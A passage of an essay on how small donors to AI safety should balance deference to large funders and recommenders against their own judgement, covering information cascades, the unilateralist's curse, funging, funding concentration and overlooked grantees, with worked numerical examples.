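There appears to be no published estimate of ρ for AI safety recommenders. Presumably ρ is higher among people who read the same applications in one SFF round than between SFF and someone working from public information.

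Some endorsements that look independent come close to being a single judgement. Giving What We Can (2023), which assesses evaluators and funds for donors, recommended Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and planned to send it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. Its staff had read Longview's public statements and some private material, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. A donor who counted Longview's fund, the recommendation and the second fund as three separate endorsements would be overcounting, because half the second fund's money would follow Longview's choices and the recommendation relied partly on information Longview supplied. Giving What We Can still added a check that few donors could make themselves.

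*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) presents a formal model of one source being heard many times. People act in turn, some after consulting a shared AI forecast and the rest with independent evidence. Onlookers see each choice but not the basis for it. The same mathematics would apply if some donors followed a recommendation post while others did their own research.

If the shared source is more accurate than two agreeing pieces of independent evidence, the crowd eventually errs as often as the source does. If each piece of independent evidence is right 65% of the time, two that agree are right 77.5% of the time. A source that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than that, so the crowd ends up wrong 20% of the time, however many people take part. The number of people who rely on the source affects only how quickly the crowd settles on its answer.

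A shared source that is less accurate than a person's own evidence does damage in a different way. Its users end up following the crowd, so their choices never reveal the source's information. When more than half of the people rely on it, wrong cascades are more common than in the standard model. They are rarer when only a few rely on it and undecided people toss coins, because onlookers discount a run of identical choices that may come from one source.

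A more accurate source can also make a crowd more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. In Wang's example, independent evidence is right 70% of the time and one person in ten uses the forecast. At certain levels of accuracy, a slight improvement in the forecast raises the chance of a wrong cascade by three or four percentage points, and the forecast's accuracy must rise by another four or five points to reverse the increase. These results assume perfectly rational people, who give others' opinions less weight because some may be repeated. Donors who mistake repeated advice for independent opinions would not get even the benefit of that adjustment.

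### Whether the adviser wants the same thing

An expert whose aims differ from a donor's can be a worse guide than the donor's own judgment. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time about which of two organizations better serves her own aims. Her aims and the donor's favour the same organization in 70% of such choices and opposite ones in the other 30%. By the donor's standards, the adviser is right in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of cases. A donor who is right 65% of the time after a single look at the organizations would do better to rely on that look. With these figures, the adviser is the better guide only if their aims favour the same organization in more than three-quarters of choices.

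Regrantorfan doubts that differences in donors' aims should matter much, and sees good donation opportunities as mostly good regardless of who donates. On this view, choosing by personal taste puts the donor ahead of the people she means to help. That is a fair warning about gifts to a friend's charity, but it applies less well where donors disagree about what would help, and regrantorfan concedes that AI safety funds disagree more than global health funds do.

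Mowshowitz, by contrast, tells readers to listen to arguments and evidence but not to let him or anyone else decide for them what is important or which strategies are promising, especially in AI policy. He says readers shouldn't fund an organization that advocates what they believe is bad policy, regardless of his own view.

The two positions are compatible if donors separate facts from aims. Someone who wants AI development to slow down can accept a grantmaker's judgment that a research group is well run and still decline to fund it. She can also choose an adviser first by aims and then by expertise. But a donor with unusual aims may find no suitable adviser, as Dickens did in 2024, and have to do more research herself.

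Copying a funder's grants is riskier than asking its staff, because a grant list also reflects limits that the donor doesn't share. Regrantorfan reports that experienced grantmakers often know of projects they like but can't fund because of urgency, public relations, a conflict of interest or their own donor's restrictions. Many of regrantorfan's best donations came from such conversations, and a donor who copied the same grantmakers' published lists would have missed them.

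### What a donor's own research is worth

Research that can't change a decision has no value for that decision. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, one or two 65% looks never outweigh her, so the donor might as well not take them. Three looks change the choice only if all three contradict the adviser. A donor who takes them and overrules her in that case is right

0.8 × (1 − 0.35³) + 0.2 × 0.65³

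of the time, or about 82%. The research has improved her accuracy by two percentage points.

Suppose the donor is choosing between an organization that would use her gift well and one that would waste it. For a gift of $5,000, being two percentage points more accurate is worth about $100, which probably doesn't pay for the three serious investigations needed to get there. For a gift of $500,000, it is worth about $10,000. If the adviser is right only 70% of the time, two investigations raise the donor's accuracy to 74%, a gain worth about $200 on a $5,000 gift.

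Published advice roughly matches this arithmetic. A *Donation guide* to AI safety, last updated in June 2025, suggests that people with up to $1,000 to give and less than an hour to spare should delegate to a fund, while those with up to 50 hours might find good opportunities themselves. *My recommendations for small donors* advises against thinking about the decision for too long unless the donor finds the thinking rewarding in itself. Regrantorfan describes young donors agonizing over how to split $500 among 20 recipients, and considers this a poor use of attention for anyone whose job already does good. Mowshowitz wants donors to do more research the more the sum means to them.

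The calculation changes for donors who already have relevant knowledge. A machine learning researcher who has worked with an applicant knows things about them without having to do research, and that knowledge may be far more than 65% reliable. Mowshowitz thinks it is best to give where you have local knowledge. Even regrantorfan counts some personal picks among their most effective gifts in many years of donating, but those picks came after years of familiarity with a field and made up only a fraction of the total.

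Deferring also takes work, because the donor first has to choose an adviser. Regrantorfan's main test is a record of verifiable results, including failed grants and rejected applications, but regrantorfan acknowledges that AI safety has fewer funds to choose from and that their records and methods are harder to assess. Donors who can't judge safety research may be no better at judging people who claim they can. But one choice of adviser can guide many gifts, so time spent on it goes further than time spent evaluating a single organization.

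### Whether following still makes a difference

Good advice achieves little when a gift only replaces someone else's money. Linch recounts that several donors had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so and thought they could act faster. In some of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project, so the donors were relying on an approval the LTFF had not given. If they had guessed correctly, their money would mostly have saved the LTFF an expense, and the projects would only have been funded sooner.

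*My recommendations for small donors* argues that such displacement is less of a concern when donors share values, beliefs and an approach to giving, because the money one gift frees will go to something the first donor also thinks worthwhile. This reply depends on donors sharing those values and on the other funder spending the money it saved. Beyond that, the premise depends on the particular organization's finances, which a recommendation seldom covers in detail.

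### When a harmful project needs only one backer

Some projects may do harm rather than just waste money, which gives donors a separate reason to pay attention to what others have declined to fund. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can start something that affects everybody. All the members want to do good, but each judges the value of the project with some error. Those who overestimate it most are the ones who act, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

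If each of N independent funders has a probability p of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly funding the project, it gets funded 41% of the time. With 20 funders, this rises to 88%, not because any funder is more careless or selfish, but because there are more chances for one of them to make the mistake.

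Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. A majority vote would do this, since at least three of the five funders would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is below 1%. Letting one funder decide for everybody, even one picked arbitrarily, would bring the risk back down to 10%. A funder who can't consult the others can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, and should demand more when there are more other possible funders. In each case people can keep their own opinion and defer only in what they do, a position summarised in the 2016 paper as "comply in action, defy in thought."

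*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse affects people who act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has acted. A funder's decision matters only if all the others decline, so she should ask what she could infer if they did. If they declined because their own evidence was unfavourable, she is probably mistaken. But the others can reason this way too, and if they do, their declining is weaker evidence against the project. In the resulting equilibrium, people with a favourable impression act only some of the time.

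The post's example has 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful project would go ahead in 99% of cases. In equilibrium, each person with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, harmful projects then go ahead in about 43% of cases, but nobody starts about 18% of good projects. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the project was harmful or good. Careful reasoning by isolated funders therefore helps, but much less than talking to one another.

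A $5,000 gift can trigger the unilateralist's curse if it is enough on its own to make something happen. It might pay for a small publicity campaign, support a researcher working on something dangerous, or supply the last few thousand dollars a project needs to start. The same gift to an organization with a $10 million budget changes little, so the case for conformity is weak.

When a bad project needs several small gifts, it is less likely to be funded by mistake, but this protection weakens as more people consider it. Suppose the project needs ten gifts of $5,000 and each potential donor has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting it. If 50 donors decide independently, the project reaches its goal only about 2.5% of the time. If 100 do, it succeeds about 55% of the time. If donors copy one another, even the smaller group may not provide this protection, because a single mistake can bring in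 the other nine gifts.

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all five funders always made the same mistakes, the harmful project would receive funding 10% of the time instead of 41%. Overlap between recommenders makes their agreement less convincing, but it also leaves fewer outliers who might fund a bad project.

A donor who takes conformity too far creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block a project. If donors refuse to support anything that any of five funders has turned down, and each funder independently rejects 10% of good projects, then 41% of good projects go unfunded. In the paper, conformity means following what the group as a whole would decide. It also depends on funders having actually refused a project, which the project's absence from a grant list doesn't prove.

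Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised a broader objection, that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses the same objection. For example, officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted to stop Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of it. The model can't show whether AI safety funders are currently too cautious or too bold.

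The case for deferring also depends on how much harm the worst projects do. In the discussion under Linch's post, a commenter from Manifund gave two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. If one project produces a benefit of 1,000, four do harm of 100 each and the rest do nothing, the total from funding everything is +600. If two produce 1,000 each, three do harm of 1,000 each and the rest do nothing, the total is −1,000. The commenter believed the first set was closer to the truth, and so worried more about missing an exceptional project than about backing a bad one. Someone who believes the second is closer has a much stronger reason to defer, but nobody has measured which is more accurate.

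### What deference costs other donors

Even when all four premises hold, a donor who defers can leave later donors less well informed. Suppose nine donors each have a private signal that is right 65% of the time, and all see the recommendation of an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Each does best to follow the adviser. The tenth donor therefore learns nothing from their gifts, and if she follows the adviser too, she is right 80% of the time. If she had known the nine private signals as well as the adviser's view, she could have been right about 88% of the time.

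The first nine donors could reveal their signals by ignoring the adviser and telling others that they had. They would then be right only 65% of the time, 15 percentage points less often than if they had deferred. Later donors would gain about 8 points each. The total gain would exceed the loss only if at least 18 gifts of the same size followed, or if a later donor gave 18 times as much. This is quite possible, since people in the field expect a large wave of new donors, but none of the nine can tell in advance whether others will learn from her gift.

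AI safety donors mostly want to reduce the danger from AI rather than build a good personal record, so in principle they should count what later donors would gain from their information. A donor can share that information without making a worse donation, by giving where the adviser suggests and separately telling others what she knew and which choice it supported. Writing this down takes her time, while the benefit goes to donors who decide after her.

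## What is lost when donors converge: marginal value, dependence and overlooked grantees

A donor who follows good advice can still waste most of her gift if too many others follow the same advice. Suppose a widely read writer recommends organization A, which can use only $1 million more this year. Ten donors each send it $200,000 without knowing about one another, so A receives $2 million. Organization B, which is just as good and could also use $1 million, receives nothing.

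The loss depends on how much good A does with its second million. If each of those dollars does a fifth as much good as a dollar of the first million, the ten gifts achieve as much as $1.2 million well spent. Five gifts to each organization would have achieved as much as $2 million well spent, so convergence lost the equivalent of $800,000, even though the recommendation was correct and every donor had a good reason to follow it.

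Some of the donors would do more good by giving to B if it did more than a fifth as much good per dollar as A does with its first million. If the two are equally good and the donors can't talk to each other, each could choose by tossing a coin. Their gifts would then achieve about $1.8 million's worth on average, which recovers three-quarters of the loss.

A could also save the surplus and raise less next year. The loss would then be mostly a delay, though a delay can end B if its founder has to take another job. This also depends on next year's donors noticing that A needs less. Mowshowitz warns that the funding estimates in his list may be out of date by the time someone reads them, and tells people planning a large gift to check with the organization first. Readers who give $5,000 are less likely to ask, but 200 of them would fill A's gap on their own.

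### When a crowd is a reason to give elsewhere

The simple cascade model assumes that the thousandth gift to an organization does as much good as the first, so nothing counteracts the pressure to imitate. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) drops this assumption. In its model, each person gets less from an option if more people have already chosen it, as with a good restaurant that has a long queue. For a donor, this "congestion cost" corresponds to the falling value of further gifts to an organization that already has plenty of money.

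Suppose Ada, Ben, Cora and later donors choose between organizations A and B, one of which is better. Each donor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first gift to the better organization is worth 100 points, and each later gift there is worth 12 points less than the one before. Gifts to the other organization are worth nothing.

Ada's signal favours A, so she gives to A. If Ben's signal favours B, his evidence is evenly balanced, and he gives to B because it has no gifts yet. So if Ben gives to A, Cora can tell that his signal favoured A too, and she puts the chance that A is better at 84%. If her own signal favours B, this falls to 70%. The table shows what she and the next two donors should do if their signals all favour B.

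| Donor whose signal favours B | Earlier gifts to A | Expected value of giving to A | Expected value of giving to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 70 − 24 = 46 | 30 |
| Dan | 3 | 70 − 36 = 34 | 30 |
| Eve | 4 | 70 − 48 = 22 | 30 |

Cora and Dan ignore their signals and copy the others. Eve also gives to B, but if her signal had favoured A, she would have been 93% sure of A and given to it despite the crowd. Her choice therefore reveals her signal, and the cascade ends after two donors.

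Congestion can greatly improve what a crowd eventually learns. When signals are right two-thirds of the time and there is no congestion, onlookers never become more than 80% sure which restaurant is better. If ten extra people in the queue are enough to cancel out the better restaurant's advantage, onlookers end up more than 96% sure. If it takes a hundred, they end up more than 99.6% sure, but more slowly, because a longer queue has to build up before anyone switches.

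The improvement depends on how steeply returns fall. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when congestion costs have an upper limit, the pressure to imitate can eventually outweigh them. When each extra person adds the same congestion cost without limit, people end up alternating between the options regardless of their private signals, and learning stops again. An organization that can always find a fairly useful way to spend another dollar may therefore keep its crowd of donors indefinitely, while one that has run out of things to buy should lose them.

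A gift to an organization that everyone knows is well funded can also be stronger evidence than an early gift. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) shows that congestion makes a choice more informative when it agrees with earlier ones, because the person had a reason to choose differently. This holds only if the donor knew about the other money. A donor who hadn't checked may have had no better reason to give than the ten donors had.

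People may respond less to congestion costs than the theory implies. Eyster and colleagues cite a 2007 internet experiment in which these costs only modestly shortened runs of identical choices, although participants in a 2010 laboratory experiment reacted strongly to them. The model also assumes that people can see every earlier choice and care only about those, whereas the ten donors could see none. A donor who gives in November may know about October's gifts but not about the large grant that will arrive in January.

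### How much of a gift a large funder absorbs

A donor can put numbers on funging. Let f be the share of her gift by which a large funder cuts its own grant, a the good that a dollar does at the organization, and m the good that a dollar does in the funder's next-best use. Each dollar the donor gives then achieves

(1 − f)a + fm.

Suppose a dollar does three units of good at the organization and one unit in the funder's next-best use.

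| Share of the gift that the funder offsets | Good done per dollar given |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

If another organization has no large funder and does 1.5 units of good per dollar, it becomes the better choice once the funder reduces its own grant by more than 75% of the gift. This offsetting, called funging, matters little if the donor thinks highly of the funder's next grant, but if she thinks that grant would do harm, full funging means her gift in effect supports work she opposes.

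Even a $5,000 gift can lead a large funder to give less. If the funder sets its grants in steps of $100,000, the gift has about a one-in-twenty chance of lowering the grant by a whole step, so the average reduction is still $5,000. A small gift escapes this funging only to the extent that the funder ignores the organization's other income.

Lightcone Commons builds this kind of sharing into its method. *Closing the LTFF*, which explains why the LTFF's managers sent most of the fund's remaining money to Lightcone Commons, describes how funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If funders with $10 million and $5 million both want to back a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. If a third funder with $5 million joins them, the shares become $150,000, $75,000 and $75,000. The project still receives $300,000, and the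 first two funders have $75,000 more to spend on whatever they wanted to support next.

That is a good result if the funder soon grants the money elsewhere. But if its staff are too busy to assess more grants, a shortage that Coefficient's staff have described, it may not spend a freed dollar this year. A donor who thinks AI safety work is urgent should then give m a lower value, because the freed dollar will fund a later grant.

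### Larks's three cases for a small donor

Larks stopped writing the annual review of AI safety organizations partly because large funders had left small donors with little to add. Larks saw three cases, and named Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that has since collapsed, as examples of large funders:

- Large funders support a large organization. Funging is almost total, so the donor can probably support any organization of this kind.
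- Large funders have rejected a large organization. There is a high chance that a donor who likes it is wrong.
- Large funders haven't heard of a small organization. Larks probably couldn't help the donor with it either.

One reader replied that such a review might now do most of its good by changing the large funders' minds.

FAR.AI, a research organization, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. A small donor's gift fully displaces money from one of these funders only if that funder tops up the budget to a fixed target. This seems unlikely to be the usual practice in 2026, since Coefficient can't keep rechecking every grantee's finances and some grantees limit how much they take from it. Larks's practical advice still holds, because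 a $5,000 gift is less than 0.02% of FAR.AI's commitments and would make a similarly small difference at any other organization with that much support.

**Organizations that large funders have rejected.** A missing grant has more possible explanations than it did when Larks wrote. Manifund quotes the head of the company that runs SFF's grant rounds as acknowledging that in 2026 the company didn't carry through some applications that evaluators had recommended. The company says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Evaluators may therefore have recommended an organization that is missing from SFF's list. An organization that Coefficient refuses may also still get money from Moskovitz, since he now gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons too. But if several funders have separately judged an organization's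 work to be poor, Larks's warning still fully applies.

Small, new projects that large funders haven't heard of now have many more places to ask for money. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, and it takes five days on average to decide on applications to its programme for the smallest grants. SFF has about 40 people who can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An unfunded project is therefore less likely than before to have been overlooked, though new projects also keep appearing.

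Small donors have lost two public funds that looked for such projects for them. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, by Giving What We Can, reports that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. EA Funds has also closed the LTFF. Giving What We Can doesn't think it can rely on its assessment of the LTFF to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team.

EA Funds argues that individuals do worse without such a fund because they mostly hear about organizations with communications staff and established networks, and these organizations tend to need an extra dollar least. It was raising money when it made this argument, but the argument fits the example of the ten donors. EA Funds also accepts that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund does.

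### The objection to thinking only about the next dollar

All these calculations estimate what one more dollar would do. Mowshowitz objects that donors who consider only this reward bad behaviour. For example, two organizations might each have $1 million, a valuable core programme costing $1 million and a minor project costing $200,000. One pays for its core programme first and asks donors for help with the minor project. The other pays for the minor project first and announces that its core programme will close unless it raises $200,000.

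A donor who compares only the effect of the next dollar will always fund an organization whose best work is at risk over one that planned responsibly, even if both would do the same work on reaching their targets. This makes it harder for the responsible organization to raise money. If enough donors do this, organizations learn to put their best work at risk. Mowshowitz therefore advises donors not to insist on being the funder of last resort.

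Mowshowitz also wants donors to reward people for what they have already done. He sees a very strong case for funding the AI Futures Project retroactively, even though it needed no money when he wrote his 2025 list. When its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, he gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticize the company. Mowshowitz thinks people who expect such rewards will be more willing to do valuable work in future.

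This is a good reason to let an organization build a reserve, but it doesn't justify sending $2 million to fill a $1 million gap. Mowshowitz defends only modest overfunding, arguing that it relieves the pressure to raise money. Rewarding past success can also make donors converge even more, because the rewards go mostly to people whose success is already visible.

### The case against one dominant funder

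Even if no gift exceeds what an organization can use, a field can depend too heavily on one funder. In July 2026 Jack Lewars, founder of the advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, said he would choose a world with two funders the size of Coefficient Giving over a world with one twice as large. His test for excessive concentration is whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left, and he thinks that for many grantees no other funder could.

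Lewars has five objections to the present arrangement. The first concerns grantees' finances, because one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organization survives. This also affects how organizations behave. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

His next objection is that a dominant funder's blind spots become the whole field's. Suppose one funder overlooks 20% of good projects. If a second funder independently overlooks the same proportion, both will miss only 4%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, both will miss about 14%. A second funder therefore adds much less if it hires similar people who make similar mistakes. Lewars agrees that this is a problem, but thinks new funders could hire capable people from outside effective altruism.

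He also worries that a scandal or a financial loss at one funder could damage everyone who relies on it, as happened when FTX's foundation collapsed. This risk depends on where the money comes from. SFF and Lightcone Commons use different evaluators from Coefficient, so they can correct its misjudgements, but Moskovitz helps fund all three. New donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would reduce the dependence on him, but many of them would have to cut their giving at the same time if the shares fell.

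Grant size is another difficulty, because a funder that assesses $100 million grants has different deadlines, checks and tolerance for risk from one that gives $100,000 to a new project. Coefficient seems to have recognized this, since in September 2026 it handed its career-change programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

The last objection comes closest to describing an information cascade. Lewars argues that a dominant funder decides which causes and organizations get a serious assessment, and that smaller funders usually follow its verdict. If he is right, the smaller funders' grants add less information than they appear to. He doesn't estimate how often this happens, and the recommendation posts by Mowshowitz, Todd and Dickens suggest that some advisers remain independent.

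Lewars acknowledges serious arguments against adding large funders. New foundations might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, and their first grants would probably be worse. They would lose economies of scale, and two funders might unknowingly pay for the same thing. More funders also worsen the unilateralist's curse, because a harmful project has more chances to find a backer. Lewars answers that he wants perhaps fifteen large funders at most, that they could share information, and that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake.

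He has an interest in the outcome because he advises major donors and runs a small global health fund that would welcome more money. He discloses this and asks readers to discount his views accordingly. He wants new donors to build up other funders without shrinking Coefficient, which he considers an outstanding grantmaker.

### Whether small donors who follow add to the dependence

A small donor who gives where Coefficient gives seems to make the grantee less dependent on Coefficient. An organization with a $1 million budget might get $800,000 from Coefficient and the rest from donors who did their own research. If donors who follow Coefficient add $100,000, Coefficient's share of the organization's income falls from 80% to 73%.

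But the followers gave because Coefficient did. If Coefficient withdraws and they do too, the organization loses $900,000 out of $1.1 million, or 82% of its income. The organization has become slightly more dependent on one funder's opinion, although its accounts make it look less dependent. Followers reduce this dependence only if they would keep giving after Coefficient left, for example because they have since come to know the work.

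The effect on the whole field depends on what followers would have done otherwise. Those who would have given nothing take no money away from other organizations. But if a follower would have supported an organization without a large funder, that organization loses a source of independent income, and it becomes harder for groups that Coefficient turns down to survive. Small donors have much less money than Coefficient, so they can do little to raise or lower the field's overall funding concentration, but they can still determine whether a project that needs $50,000 gets funded.

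### Grantees whose merits are hard to see

Donors who follow others can only copy a choice that somebody has already made and published. This puts grantees whose quality outsiders can't easily verify at a disadvantage from the start. Individuals are the most common example, because they lack an institute's accounts, staff and list of publications.

Unusual research agendas can be just as hard to judge. Mowshowitz values research outside the mainstream, such as agent foundations, a mathematical approach to how goal-directed systems reason. A donor who can't follow the mathematics has no simple test result to rely on instead. If few specialists work on an idea, there may also be no independent expert to ask.

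A funder may think advocacy is worthwhile and still be legally unable to fund it. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American law bars private foundations from funding political campaigns and tightly restricts their funding of lobbying. Individuals face fewer limits. Donors who assume a lobbying group is weak because it has no Good Ventures grant are therefore mistaking a legal restriction for a judgement of quality.

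Funds open to public donors have similar restrictions. According to *Closing the LTFF*, many of the grants the fund's managers found most exciting also created the most legal risk for their parent organization. These included grants to individuals and companies, and grants for work close to policy. The manager who wrote the announcement had gradually begun to consider only grants the parent organization could easily handle. EA Funds is trying to reduce these difficulties for the new fund.

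Wealthier donors can avoid some of this. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, by Longview Philanthropy, explains that reports on its private funds go only to their donors, so those funds can support confidential or riskier projects. A donor who gives $5,000 mainly sees projects that a funder is willing to defend in public.

Applicants also change their work to suit funders. Mowshowitz thinks that researchers who must regularly justify themselves to funders lose time and avoid ambitious projects. Anonymous donors support his own writing with almost no conditions, and he recommends unconditional grants to individuals whom a donor trusts. However, donors who make such grants give up the regular reports that might reveal a mistake.

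### How one refusal leads to the next

Refusals can cascade as gifts do, but how much a missing grant should count against a project depends on whether the funder considered that project.

Imagine 100 small projects, of which 30 are worth funding. A large funder looks at half of them, chosen at random, and judges each correctly 80% of the time. Of the 15 good projects it sees, it funds 12 and declines 3. Of the 35 bad ones, it funds 7 and declines 28. It doesn't look at the other 15 good and 35 bad projects.

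The next table shows what a donor should believe about a project that this funder hasn't supported. The last column assumes that she knows the people involved and has a favourable impression, which is right 80% of the time and independent of the funder's view.

| What the donor knows | Chance that the project is worth funding | Chance after her favourable impression |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it has no grant | 22% | 53% |
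| The funder never looked at it | 30% | 63% |
| The funder looked and declined it on its merits | 10% | 30% |

If the donor has an equally favourable impression of two projects, she should support the one the funder never saw and decline the one it turned down. If she wrongly assumes the funder rejected both, she will decline a project that has a 63% chance of being good.

A second funder in her position would also decline after hearing of the refusal, whatever its own impression, so the second refusal would add no information.

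An applicant whom both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF turned down might once have been assessed by some of the same people both times. The chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and EA Funds later announced that they would step down as chairs so that the organizations could become more separate.

SFF's process can also make a project that drew no early interest look as if it had been rejected. Applicants secure a place in the main round by first winning one of SFF's fast grants, and SFF says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. So a project that interests none of the people who approve fast grants will rarely reach the main recommenders. Outsiders who see only the final list can't tell that the recommenders never considered it.

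### Local knowledge and adverse selection

Mowshowitz argues that donors should be most eager to fund work that they understand and others don't. If large funders struggle to assess a project, a donor who knows the people involved can supply money that probably wouldn't come from anyone else. She also avoids the worst of adverse selection, because she knows why the project has no money.

Her gift can also help later donors, because it reflects what she privately knows. Mowshowitz mentions that such a donor can provide "social proof" for others, though people who copy her without learning her reasons may start a new cascade.

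Local knowledge helps only if it is reliable. In the example with 100 projects, a favorable impression that is right 65% of the time raises the chance that an unseen project is worth funding only from 30% to 44%. A donor may enjoy a friend's company and mistake this for evidence about his research. She may also not know what went wrong with his last grant, which another funder might have on file.

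Mowshowitz's argument depends on other funders not having seen the project. The simplest way for a donor to check is to ask the applicant where they have applied, how each funder responded and whether she may see the feedback. With the applicant's permission, she can then ask the funders whether they assessed the project and, if they declined it, whether they doubted the work or lacked the money. A funder may keep its reasons confidential, but it can often confirm that it never assessed the project.

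A funder's silence about a project is sometimes almost no evidence about the project's quality. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety funding, that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests and that Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. Other applicants are still waiting for a decision. Coefficient allows up to three months to decide on some applications, and the Transformative AI Fund warns that its replies are taking longer than the usual six to eight weeks.

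A project may also have passed an assessment and still lack money. At least 58 of the projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed in 2026 got nothing from that round. The reviewers may have prioritized the best ones, in which case some adverse selection would remain, though much less than among projects they judged to be poor.

Distinguishing overlooked projects from rejected ones may soon matter more. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the LTFF, and had confirmed 15 evaluators by November 2026. This gives obscure projects more chances of a second opinion, but it also makes an unfunded project more likely to be one that several people have already seen and rejected.

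### What happened to projects that large funders had not supported

The best-documented successes come from Manifund's regrantors, who decide on their own where to send other people's donations. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal for that programme, describes several small early grants:

- Four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. It later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, worth $160 million.
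- Joel Becker gave $7,200 in October 2023 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant paid for five weeks of research. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million.
- Two regrantors provided the first $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which now makes tools for studying the inside of AI models. DeepMind and Anthropic both use them.
- Two regrantors gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a publication that then had a budget of $35,000 a year. It now has five full-time staff, and its later funders include Coefficient.

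These cases show that people with local knowledge can find good projects before large funders do, but not that large funders had rejected any of them. Most were first grants to people who had barely begun to raise money, so they belong with the projects that large funders hadn't seen. Manifund also cites the $335,000 it sent to Apollo Research, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given $2 million by then.

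Manifund also chose these examples because they went well. The grants it describes in detail add up to about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million its regrantors had given. A fair assessment would have to include the other 86%, which Manifund lists on a public dashboard.

Judging grants by later funding is a further problem. Manifund treats its $143,000 for Timaeus like an investment and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million because Resolution received such a large grant. This calculation measures how well the regrantors anticipated Coefficient's opinion. If Coefficient overrates Resolution, the regrantors made the same mistake earlier. A project that did excellent work but never impressed a large funder would count as a failure.

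Lightcone Infrastructure comes closer to a real test, because Open Philanthropy had considered it and was unwilling to fund it in 2024. Two years later Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy had been giving away, agreed to provide about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Because that money is for other projects, it shows some trust in Lightcone as an organizer but doesn't show that the earlier refusal was wrong.

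There appears to be no public study of what became of AI safety projects after large funders declined them. The 58 or more projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed without funding would be a good place to start. Researchers could record which of them later found money elsewhere, and ask specialists who don't know the funding history to judge the work after two years. To learn whether large funders were right when they rejected projects on their merits, researchers would also need those funders' lists of rejected applicants, which are private.

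## Ways to use other donors' judgement and keep one's own

A donor can follow other people's advice without setting aside what she knows herself. Some ways to do this take only a few minutes of writing, while others need an institution that collects many opinions and uses them to make grants. Most are based on theory, and few have measured results.

### Writing down reasons and doubts

A gift shows later donors only that somebody preferred one organization. If the donor also publishes a note explaining why they chose it and how confident they were, later donors are closer to the case in which Bikhchandani and colleagues expect people to learn the truth eventually.

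Reasons can still mislead if they mix a donor's own evidence with other people's opinions. Suppose five donors look into a project that starts with even odds of being good. Each finds separate evidence against it, which lowers her estimate to 40%. Each also knows that a funder who is right 80% of the time supports the project, which raises her estimate to 73%. A reader who treats the five final estimates as independent will be more than 99% sure that the project is good. If the donors had stated their 40% estimates separately, the reader could have combined them with the funder's recommendation, counted once, and arrived at about 35%.

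A donor can state both views in one sentence, such as "40% on my own evidence, 73% after counting the funder's support". This would have helped readers of the list that included CLTR, because its author didn't admit to deferring until somebody asked. The main difficulty is social, because the donor has to disagree publicly with a funder or a grantee. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice Initiative*, two donors who published comments on every project they considered, including those they turned down, acknowledged that some of their notes were blunt.

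The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes some disagreement in a shorter form. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts one asterisk on any grant that a recommender wished to disown publicly, and two if at least two recommenders did. Two of the 88 grants are marked. The announcement doesn't give the recommenders' reasons, so outsiders learn that insiders disagreed but not why.

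### Judging before reading

A donor who reads the verdict first may never form an independent impression. The two donors in the Community Choice example avoided this over three evenings. Each went through the projects alone and marked them yes, no or maybe before comparing notes. Once they had agreed on which projects to fund, each could vote for standouts, and a project with both votes received $100. This procedure probably takes too much time for gifts that small, but it would suit two friends with $50,000 to give.

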